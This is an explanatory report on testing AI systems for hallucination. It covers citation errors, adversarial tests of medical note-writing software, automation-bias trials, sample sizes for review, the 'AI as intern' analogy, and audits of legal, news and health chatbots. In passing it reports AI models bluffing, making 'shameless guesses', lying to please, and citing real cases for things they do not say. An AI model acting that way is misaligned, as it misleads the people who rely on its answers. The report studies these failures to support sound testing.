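#### Legal citations

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) checked the laws and court decisions that three older models cited in their exam answers. It found that 66.9% of the citations to court decisions were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the citations to laws.

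With no examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o3 hallucinated 34.7% of its citations and GPT-4o hallucinated 11.7%. But o3 cited far more often, and 445 of its citations were sound, compared with 91 of GPT-4o's. Which model a marker prefers would therefore depend on whether they care more about legal support or invented authorities. Adding example answers and legal provisions to the prompt cut o3's hallucination rate to 22.8%. Software can check whether a case exists, which leaves lawyers more time to judge whether it supports the argument.

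### Trying to make the system fail

Ordinary questions may not reach a system's weak points, so specialists should also write cases designed to cause errors. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* tested note-writing software this way, with deliberately difficult simulated visits before clinical use. Clinicians gave the notes lower ratings than those reported in published studies of live use. Because the simulated cases were harder, the lower ratings do not show that the software was worse.

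Errors found in other studies are a good source of test cases. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, the software recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, so a tester could script a visit in which a couple discuss both their prescriptions. The summaries of heart attack calls sometimes listed a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it. A tester could check for this error with a script in which a doctor proposes a drug and then decides against it.

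Asgari and colleagues also tested a safeguard they had added, a step in which the model revised its own draft. They gave this step a note containing known hallucinations and omissions to see how many it would repair. Deployers can test any automatic check this way.

A failure found by an attack shows that an error can happen but not how often, so specialists should keep these cases apart from the questions they use to estimate an error rate. Once the team has fixed a failure, it can add the case to the questions it reruns after every change.

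### Do professionals notice wrong answers?

Many deployers rely on a professional to catch errors that testing misses. Controlled trials suggest that trained people often fail to catch wrong advice, although few of these trials directly measure how many errors people notice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

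The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so its average understates the effect. If that group did as well as the other on its three sound cases, it ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the flawed ones. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so those who read the wrong advice may have done even worse.

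The result does not show what share of the errors physicians noticed, because a physician could spot the error and still miss the diagnosis, or overlook it and reach the diagnosis unaided. The study also had no group without advice, so part of the gap may come from losing a correct suggestion rather than from following a false one. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did have a baseline, and wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below it.

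Experience helps specialists catch errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
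|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results come from images and simulated advice, not text from a language model, so the percentages do not apply to chatbots. They do show that a suggestion can lead specialists to give a wrong answer in a field they know well.

Two studies of models' own errors are more encouraging. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one invented passage, which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians worked from that draft, and all but the least experienced removed the passage. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a Google medical model. Cardiologists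 overseeing the model identified most of the hallucinations, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall.

The difference may depend on how easily the doctor can check the claim. The patient's record shows whether anyone applied a splint, but a wrong diagnosis can fit most of the symptoms. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI system more as its output becomes harder to verify. The emergency study covers only one error, though, so it cannot establish a general detection rate.

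#### Warnings beside the answer

A deployer can try to direct reviewers' attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the six-case design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

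The warnings may work less well in practice. The researchers planted these errors, so the three rating models had no particular reason to share them. When a model makes a mistake of its own, the rating models may make it too, and the light could then be green beside a wrong answer. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

### Marking a test is different from approving an answer

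A doctor may catch far fewer errors when approving a note between appointments than when reviewing notes in a test. In a test, the doctor knows that the task is to find errors, has the source open, and has to make a decision about each sentence. Asgari and colleagues' software also highlighted the passages in the transcript that best matched each sentence. Between appointments, the doctor has other things to do and may have only memory to check the note against.

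*From authoring to editing* argues that human approval works as a safeguard only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review, and that published studies of note-writing software establish neither. Those studies mostly measure time saved and the burden on doctors. The best figure for ordinary review comes from speech-recognition software, an older technology. According to *For the record*, a review of the field, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by that software from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions are harder to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

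Edit records give some evidence of whether a review took place. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. This doesn't prove carelessness, because 68% of the drafts that physicians rated had no faults to correct. The differences between physicians are more informative. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, although ratings of the notes were similar across specialties. Habit probably explains more of that range than draft quality does.

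Checking drafts carefully before approving them also uses up the time the system was supposed to save. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafted replies to patients' messages can leave physicians with more editing. Lawyers must sign their court filings, yet *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* notes that prominent firms were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026.

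A deployer therefore can't assume that its staff will catch errors at the rate that paid markers did. It could measure their rate by mixing drafts with known errors into a simulated queue and having staff review it at their normal pace. The queue should be simulated because planting errors in real patients' notes would be dangerous.

### How many answers to review

Suppose a fraction p of a system's answers is wrong and a reviewer notices a fraction s of the wrong ones. Each reviewed answer then reveals an error with probability ps. The probability that n answers all reveal nothing is (1 − ps)ⁿ, so

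chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

The second column of the table below applies this to a system that is wrong 1% of the time and a reviewer who notices 70% of errors.

The formula also works in reverse. If n answers reveal no error, the true error rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which so clean a result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − ps)ⁿ = 0.05

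Solving for p gives

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s ≈ 3 / (n × s)

This approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For a perfect reviewer, the approximation becomes 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Answers reviewed | Chance of finding an error (p = 1%, s = 70%) | Upper limit on p if none found, s = 100% | Upper limit on p if none found, s = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
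| 50 | 30% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 50% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 200 | 75% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 300 | 88% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 97% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

If 1% of answers contain an error, a specialist who reviews 50 of them would find none seven times out of ten. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the specialist would have to read 427 answers. That would take 32 hours at 4.5 minutes each, or more than ten working weeks at the hour per answer that HalluHard's annotators needed. If dangerous errors occur in only one answer in 1,000, the number of answers rises to about 4,300. A pharmacy would do better to draw a separate, larger sample of questions about doses than to rely on a general sample to include enough of them.

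A second reviewer raises the share of errors noticed. If each reviewer independently notices 70%, together they notice 91%, and 328 answers are enough for the same 95% chance. But that takes 656 readings instead of 427. In practice, the gain is smaller because reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle mistakes. When the aim is only to discover whether errors occur, one reviewer reading more answers is more efficient. A second reviewer is worthwhile when the deployer needs to measure agreement or settle what counts as an error.

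The deployer also has to estimate s, the share of errors the reviewer catches, and can do so by planting errors. If the reviewer notices 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. If s is 56%, a review of 300 answers that finds no errors rules out error rates above about 1.8%, compared with 1.4% if s is 70%. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones, which would make even the 1.8% limit too low.

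All of these figures are valid only if the reviewed answers are a random sample of those the product will give, and one error does not make another more likely. Testing 25 rewordings of one question about refunds is closer to running one test than 25. Questions that a specialist chose for their difficulty are not a random sample, and neither are the easy ones in a sales demonstration. Users' questions from a small pilot are a better source if the deployer picks them at random and the pilot's users resemble the eventual users.

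In Asgari and colleagues' best result for omissions, one of their final prompts produced no major omissions in 25 notes. Even if the doctors missed nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 11% of notes. That limit doesn't strictly apply, because the team had revised its prompts after seeing the results on the same consultations. A final check needs cases that nobody has used to improve the system.

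### What guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a voluntary companion to its general framework for managing AI risks. The profile uses "confabulation" to mean confidently stated but false content, a broader meaning than either of the technical ones in research on detection.

The guidance suggests comparing outputs with known correct data, and checking sources and citations before and after deployment. It warns against drawing conclusions from narrow or anecdotal assessments, and notes that passing a professional licensing exam does not guarantee reliability in that profession. It also covers attempts by specialists, members of the public or both to make a system fail, and lists excessive trust in automated output as a risk. It does not set an acceptable error rate or say how many answers to review,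 so a deployer could follow it and still review only 50 answers.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who report on medical summaries, is more specific. It calls for at least two independent experts for each review, a statistical justification for the number of experts, and 95% confidence intervals where they apply. A deployer could follow the same rules in its own tests and also report the number of answers reviewed and the reviewers' measured detection rate.

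## The comparison with an entry-level employee

A manager who never reads a testing checklist may still have heard the advice to treat the model like an entry-level employee, which means giving it small tasks, checking its work, and trusting it with more as its work proves reliable. This works well as a plan for testing a system before launch, but less well when a company starts treating the system as a member of staff, because some managers then check its work less carefully.

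### How the comparison spread

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, popularised the comparison in May 2023 with *On-boarding your AI Intern*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He described AI models as "weird, somewhat alien interns" that work extremely fast and sometimes lie to please. He advised readers to learn the intern's strengths and weaknesses, give it a job description, and spend at least five to ten hours working with it. He expected that, for the time being, people could leave very few tasks to a model without checking its work. In a footnote, he called the intern a very loose analogy. The month before, he had argued that many of the analogies people used for AI were hurting their understanding of it (Willison, 2023).

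Companies soon repeated the idea. Stride's *LLMs are the ultimate interns* (2023) recommended the post that same month, and Mollick told Microsoft's WorkLab, "You have to think of it like an intern." Later writers mostly agreed that the work needs close supervision. Seth's Blog's *The best intern on the team* (2025) tells professionals to double-check everything and not to blame the intern for mistakes they didn't check for. Lieberman's *Treat AI Like Your Genius Intern* (2026) recommends giving the model one low-stakes job and supervising it closely until the user has reason to trust it somewhat. A TribLive commentary compares AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, to junior staff who are fast, confident and often wrong. Executives have gone further, with 76% of those in a 2025 survey cited by Fortune (2026) seeing such agents more as coworkers than as tools.

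By November 2024, Mollick had dropped the intern analogy. He wrote in *Getting started with AI* that it led people to use AI "in very constrained ways", since the best models were probably much better than any intern but also weirder. He suggested thinking of AI instead as an infinitely patient new coworker who forgets everything at the start of each conversation. The website UX Tigers had also called the intern metaphor naïve and limiting by late 2024.

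This objection is that people expect too little of a model. Hallucination is more dangerous when people expect too much, and Mollick has warned about that separately. He told MIT Sloan that everyone tends to "fall asleep at the wheel" once a model is good enough. In *On Working with Wizards*, published in September 2025, he compared the newest models to wizards who produce finished work through steps the user cannot see. He had to check an AI-made video about his own writing several times before he was satisfied that its numbers were right, even though nobody was better placed to check it. An employer normally knows the job better than an intern does, but a company loses that advantage when it uses a model for work its staff can't do.

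### Hiring steps as tests

A new employee may bluff when a customer asks something they don't know, especially if they think admitting ignorance looks bad. Employers can't see the bluff directly, so they define the job, give candidates sample work, check early results and add duties as the employee's record grows. Most deployers can't see inside a model either, but they can turn each of these steps into a test.

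| Hiring step | Test of a model | What to do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Write a job description | List the questions the system must answer, those it must decline, and the source for each | Make the standing instructions match the list |
| Read the references | Look up benchmark scores | Use only scores for the same model and settings |
| Hold an interview | Have specialists mark answers to real tasks | Ask each question several times, since answers vary |
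| Ask something the candidate can't know | Remove the answer from the documents | Add similar questions that the documents do answer |
| Correct a mistake | Ask the question again | Ask in a new conversation as well as the same one |
| Set a probation period | Review a random sample from a small pilot | Set the number of answers reviewed, not the number of weeks |
| Widen the duties | Test each new type of question | Don't rely on the record from other types |

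Mollick developed the interview step in *Giving your AI a Job Interview* (2025). His main example is OpenAI's GDPval test, for which experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote realistic projects that would take a specialist four to seven hours. Several models and a second group of experts did each project, and a third group graded the results without knowing which came from a model. Grading took more than an hour per question. The best models of the time beat the human experts in software development and personal financial advice but lost easily to pharmacists and industrial engineers.

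A deployer could run a much smaller version of this comparison by mixing its own employees' answers with the model's before specialists mark them. The employees' scores would also provide a pass mark, which published guidance rarely does. Mollick suggests asking whether the model is more reliable than the most reliable human available at that moment, according to MIT Sloan. By that standard, a model would have to be more reliable at a hospital with a pharmacist on duty than at a help desk that is otherwise closed at night. Mollick thinks even a model that passes needs checking.

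Mixing the answers would also test the assumption behind the comparison, that the model and the staff make the same kinds of mistakes. That assumption may be wrong, since the model left out more than clinicians did in Asgari and colleagues' study. A supervisor who checks the model's notes as if a colleague had written them could easily overlook omissions.

### Where a model differs from a new hire

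An employee who is told that the refund period is 14 days will normally remember it the next day. A model may not carry the correction into the next conversation, as Mollick's comparison to a forgetful coworker suggests, so the deployer has to put it in the documents, the standing instructions or the product's memory, if it has one. Retraining the model is riskier than telling an employee, because Kaplan and colleagues found that new facts can damage what a model has stored about similar names. In 2023 Mollick advised pointing out an error and asking for something better, as one would with a person. A tester should also object to some correct answers, since models sometimes change those too when challenged.

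A deployer can repeat the same test after every change to the system and compare the results, because a model that keeps nothing from earlier runs doesn't have the advantage of a job candidate who has already seen the questions. The results are comparable only if nobody has adjusted the system to suit those questions.

A model's abilities are also uneven in ways that an experienced interviewer would not expect. Employers assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do easier related ones. DeepSeek-V3 could write fluent prose but miscounted the Ds in its own name. Mollick asked several models for a paragraph about a character with 47 words left to speak, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost count of the words. Both models are old, and newer ones will have different gaps. A model's good record on refund questions is therefore weak evidence that it will answer warranty questions correctly, and it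 should be trusted only on the kinds of questions it has already handled well.

An employee caught bluffing risks embarrassment, a bad appraisal or dismissal. Developers can penalise a model's wrong answers during training, before the deployer receives it, but the deployer cannot reliably get the same effect by stating a penalty in the prompt. The threat of consequences works only on the people who choose, test and approve the system. A tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own words.

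Finally, one fault in a model can reach every user. An employee who misremembers the refund period misleads only the customers at one desk, and a colleague may overhear and correct them. An employee who answers 400 questions a month and gets 1% wrong gives four wrong answers, while a model with the same error rate that answers 20,000 gives 200. Copies of a model also share the same faults, unlike a group of employees, who are likely to have different misconceptions. An error rate that a shop tolerates in a trainee may therefore be too high for its chatbot, and the few dozen pieces of work that a supervisor might read during a trainee's probation are too few to reveal it.

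### The student in an exam

Kalai and colleagues compare the model to a student who guesses in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, calls the resulting answers "shameless guesses". The student comparison is a better explanation of why models bluff than the employee comparison, because it requires only a marking scheme that rewards guesses. A new hire bluffs to protect a reputation, which a model doesn't need in order to bluff.

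According to OpenAI's preprint, people learn the value of admitting doubt after they leave school, whereas developers continue to judge models mainly by exams. Deploying a model is like hiring someone who is excellent at taking exams but has never held a job in which wrong answers cost somebody money.

The choice of word may also affect whom people hold responsible. *Worth Reading* (2026), a post on the ipSpace blog about Alexander's essay, suggests that "hallucination" sounds like something nobody can help, while everyone knows who is responsible for a shameless guess. The post is about AI companies, but its point also applies to a deployer that launches a system without testing it.

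The exam comparison has limits too. Students usually know which of their answers were guesses, but one reader who replied to Alexander on Astral Codex Ten doubted that models do, noting that brain activity can differ between true and false memories without the person being aware of it. The experiments on models' internal activity are consistent with that doubt, since a signal that predicts an error often has no effect on the answer. Guessing also doesn't explain every hallucination. A student who has learned a wrong date isn't guessing, and a model that adds a condition to a refund policy had been given the right page. An exam with better marking would still miss many of these errors, so the deployer needs to test the model on the actual job, with its documents and its users' questions.

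### When a company makes the model an "employee"

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a study by Emma Wiles of Boston University and three colleagues from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), who tested whether this affects how carefully managers check the agents' work. Of 1,261 human resources and finance managers surveyed, 31% said their organisation framed AI as a teammate or employee, and 23% said it listed AI agents on its charts.

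The managers then received five documents with built-in errors and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, and a third that a human employee named Alex had. All three groups received the same documents. About a third of the managers did not return for this part, and the analysis covers 813 managers.

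The label made no statistically significant difference across all managers, but it did make a difference among those whose companies already listed AI agents on their org charts. The table uses the averages and estimated effects from *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a March draft they marked as preliminary. Each cell gives the result for the "AI tool" label, then the approximate result for the "AI employee" label.

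| Outcome | All managers | Managers with AI agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 41% → 41% | 37% → 30% |
| Overall review score (F1) | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Asked for further review when this could cost them | 46% → 48% | 50% → 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% → 58% | 51% → 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% → 17% | 19% → 27% |

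The draft's headline figures, a 16% fall in "error catching" and a 44% rise in requests for further review, are both relative changes in the right-hand column. The 16% is the fall in F1, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were real errors. The share of errors caught fell slightly more, by about 19%.

According to Wiles, managers feel responsible for what they produce with a tool and for what their human staff produce, but not for the work of an AI employee. She described their attitude as "But it's not your problem" in The Star's *We’re only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. She told HCAMag for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that people who make a mistake in a spreadsheet blame themselves, but if they call the spreadsheet Steve, they may start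 to think that Steve made it. One manager in the study said colleagues already ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" about their company's agent.

#### How strong the evidence is

The result for the smaller group is plausible but needs repeating. If these managers made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, there were only about 60 of them under each label. Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but they could not assign which companies had AI agents on their charts. Those companies tended to be larger and were more often in technology, and their managers were less senior. The researchers found that company size, industry and daily AI use did not produce the same pattern, but their checks did not cover seniority.

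The labels also differed in more than name. The instructions told managers in the tool group that they had only recently started using the tool, but described ALEX-3 as having been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked less because they took those six months as a sign that ALEX-3's work had been acceptable. That would be a reasonable way to treat a person, and the advice about earned trust encourages the same reasoning.

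The rise in requests for further review looks less harmful given how managers were rewarded. They gained raffle-style tickets for requesting it if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost tickets if they had caught more. Most had caught fewer than half, so asking was usually the right choice. In companies with AI agents on the organization chart, the employee label raised the share of managers who chose correctly by about 17 percentage points. The experiment shows that the work would have moved to somebody else, but it did not include the second review, so it can't show whether more errors would have reached the final documents.

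Across the full sample, managers missed about 59% of the errors under the tool label, even though they knew they were reviewing documents and had nothing else to do for 20 minutes. On average, the other labels made almost no difference. Like the trials with doctors, this suggests that a deployer should worry about how much its reviewers miss even if it never gives the system a name.

#### How the press reported it

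Many accounts leave out the result for the full sample. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a Harvard Business Review article, states that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, without limiting this to companies with AI agents on their organisation charts. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) and O'Donnell's MIT Technology Review article, *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026), repeat the figure. Fortune (2026) also reported in May that the group told about an AI employee found fewer errors. Journalists are not solely responsible for the omission, since the short summary by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, including Wiles, also leaves out the full-sample result.

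Krass and The Star both report it. HCAMag says the label barely changed what most managers did and gives the same 16% for the rest. It describes a July 2026 version of the paper with the new subtitle "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight".

### Keeping the tests and dropping the title

The hiring procedure is the useful part of the comparison because it gives people who know nothing about machine learning a sensible order for the tests and reminds them to include questions likely to draw made-up answers. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, argues for treating agents like employees mostly in the sense of giving them defined roles and clear boundaries, evaluating them regularly and making humans responsible for oversight. An organisation can do all of this without giving an agent a name or a place on the organisation chart.

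The job title can weaken review, at least in companies where staff take it seriously, and no measured benefit offsets that risk. Fuller expects the employee approach to make people more willing to adopt AI, but Wiles and colleagues found no such effect from the label. Their test had little room to detect one, because about 90% of the managers in the tool group already wanted to adopt AI.

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. The draft adds minimum standards of review for high-stakes decisions, and a second review that supplements the first instead of replacing it. A deployer that still wants to call its system Alex can measure the name's effect on its staff before launch by randomly assigning reviewers to two simulated queues and counting the errors each group catches. Both queues would contain the same drafts with planted errors, but one would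 be labelled as Alex's work and the other as the output of a tool.

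## Audits of systems already in use

Once a product is released, people outside the company can also audit it by asking it a planned set of questions and having experts mark the answers. Auditors see what a customer sees, including the links and any mistakes the product picked up from the web that day, whereas most benchmarks run a model in a setup the tester controls. Three well-known audits found faults in between a sixth and a half of answers, but they counted different faults, and only the first set out to measure hallucination.

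### Legal research tools

In 2023, the two companies that dominate legal research in the United States, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, began selling AI tools that answer lawyers' questions from the companies' databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw tool. Neither company had published evidence for its claim, so Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested the tools themselves in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024).

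The researchers publicly registered 202 questions before putting them to the tools, so they could not keep only the ones the tools answered badly. They had already tried one of the tools by then. Eighty were general questions about legal doctrine, and 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as which judge wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May.

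Markers with legal expertise first decided whether each answer was correct, then whether the cited authority supported it. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. A "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate, but one that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, counts as a hallucination because the case does not support the answer. A "yes" without a citation is incomplete, and so is a refusal. A marker who had not seen the earlier labels regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.77.

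| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

With 202 questions, a rate of 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate, but only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. It produced nearly as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error.

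All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did when it had no documents, so retrieval probably helped. The comparison favours the tools, though, because Magesh and colleagues told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discourages a model from declining to answer. The tools were most accurate on the questions with false premises, so trick questions do not explain their errors.

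#### Real cases cited for things they do not say

One answer from Westlaw's tool stated that part of the money from a fraudulent loan counts as returned when the lender receives the collateral, and cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The case is real, but the Court held the opposite. Another answer stated that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the game's maker, the defendant in the case.

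Both citations are to real cases, just as models tested on HalluHard miscited real papers. To spot the error, a reader has to separate what the court decided from what the parties argued. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, which a simple search exposes.

They also noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against bad citations hid the evidence a lawyer needed to catch the error.

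#### What the vendors replied

LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the tests. The company said it promised "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". In a narrow sense, this claim can be true even if the tool misdescribes every case it cites, as long as each link opens a real document. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided.

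Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted it only after the first version of the study came out, so the Westlaw tests came later. One of its executives appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented authorities, while another defined it as plausible responses that are completely false. A buyer should therefore ask which errors a vendor's claim about hallucination covers, and whether anyone has checked the cited text against the answer.

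### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a much larger audit for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an international alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked AI assistants 30 shared questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organisers took the questions from real audience searches and did not select them for difficulty.

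The broadcasters used the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They called an accuracy issue significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

The headline result was that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The study's published counts make it possible to separate the kinds of fault:

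| Significant issue | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Facts, apart from quotations | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
| Quotations, where the answer had any | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Missing context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest share of factual errors. Its main fault was poor sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers and made a wrong or unverifiable sourcing claim in 54%, often by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. Readers can't check answers with these faults, but the answers may still be true.

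The test's prompts may have caused some of Gemini's sourcing issues. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster instead of finding its articles. Few ordinary users add such a request. Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a sourcing issue falls from 31% to 18%.

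The accuracy figures do not isolate invented facts either, and the study gives no separate rate for them. It found significant accuracy issues, including problems with quotations, in 20% of answers, but many of these were outdated statements. Copilot, for example, named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Some inventions were counted under sourcing instead, including links to articles that never existed on the site of NRK, Norway's public broadcaster.

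Quotation errors are closer to what people usually mean by hallucination. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave a city council statement that the journalists could not find anywhere. It also changed "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" in a direct quotation from a union leader.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they want regulation of AI companies and more control over their own content. Hiding the assistants' names prevented journalists from favouring one over another, but they could still have been strict with all of them.

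The BBC had run a smaller test about six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's tests that had a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The share with accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is also imperfect because the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still relying on the 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July 2026, which suggests that it had no newer round to cite.

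### Health questions meant to cause trouble

A study of health advice by Tiller and colleagues, published in BMJ Open in April 2026, used much harder prompts. Five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok) each answered 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers and found 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic (HealthDay, 2026).

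"Problematic" is broader than "hallucinated", because the raters scored completeness as well as accuracy. The questions were also meant to push the chatbots towards misleading advice or, as Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), to put "strain" on them. The chatbots did better on closed questions than on open-ended ones. The study estimates how often chatbots give poor answers to questions designed to elicit them, so reports that chatbots get half of medical questions wrong misdescribe it.

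Two findings relate more directly to hallucination. The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, and none reliably produced a fully accurate list of references, according to The New Daily (2026). The study is less useful for ranking the chatbots because each gave only 50 answers, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

### Chatbots in the second half of 2026

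Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, ran the most informative audit of current chatbots. From mid-July 2026, it asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, according to the Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* from TRT Haber. That makes about 7,700 answers if every run succeeded.

The chatbots were generally right and resisted well-established false claims. Many of the reported errors involved dates. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave different answers on different days when asked when England last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on some days they said 2022, so an auditor who asked only once could have recorded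 either answer.

Gemini made a subtler mistake when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. It found a total of 14,526 arrivals up to 1 August, subtracted the 2,316 who came in July, and answered 12,210. The subtraction is correct, but the result includes the arrivals on 1 August. A checker that only looked for the two input figures in official data would have found both and missed the error.

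Closed-book benchmarks such as SimpleQA, which avoids time-sensitive questions, can't easily detect these faults. An audit also finds problems in the sources a product can reach. In October 2026, McGill University researchers told Canadian MPs that 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice late in the Quebec election campaign came from one error-filled hobby website built by AI, according to Global News' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*. Almost all Quebec newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their articles.

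The 39% is the share of advice that came from the site, not the share that was false. When ChatGPT repeated one of the site's errors, its answer was grounded but false. The EBU study would have understated this problem, because broadcasters that normally block AI assistants lifted their blocks for the test.

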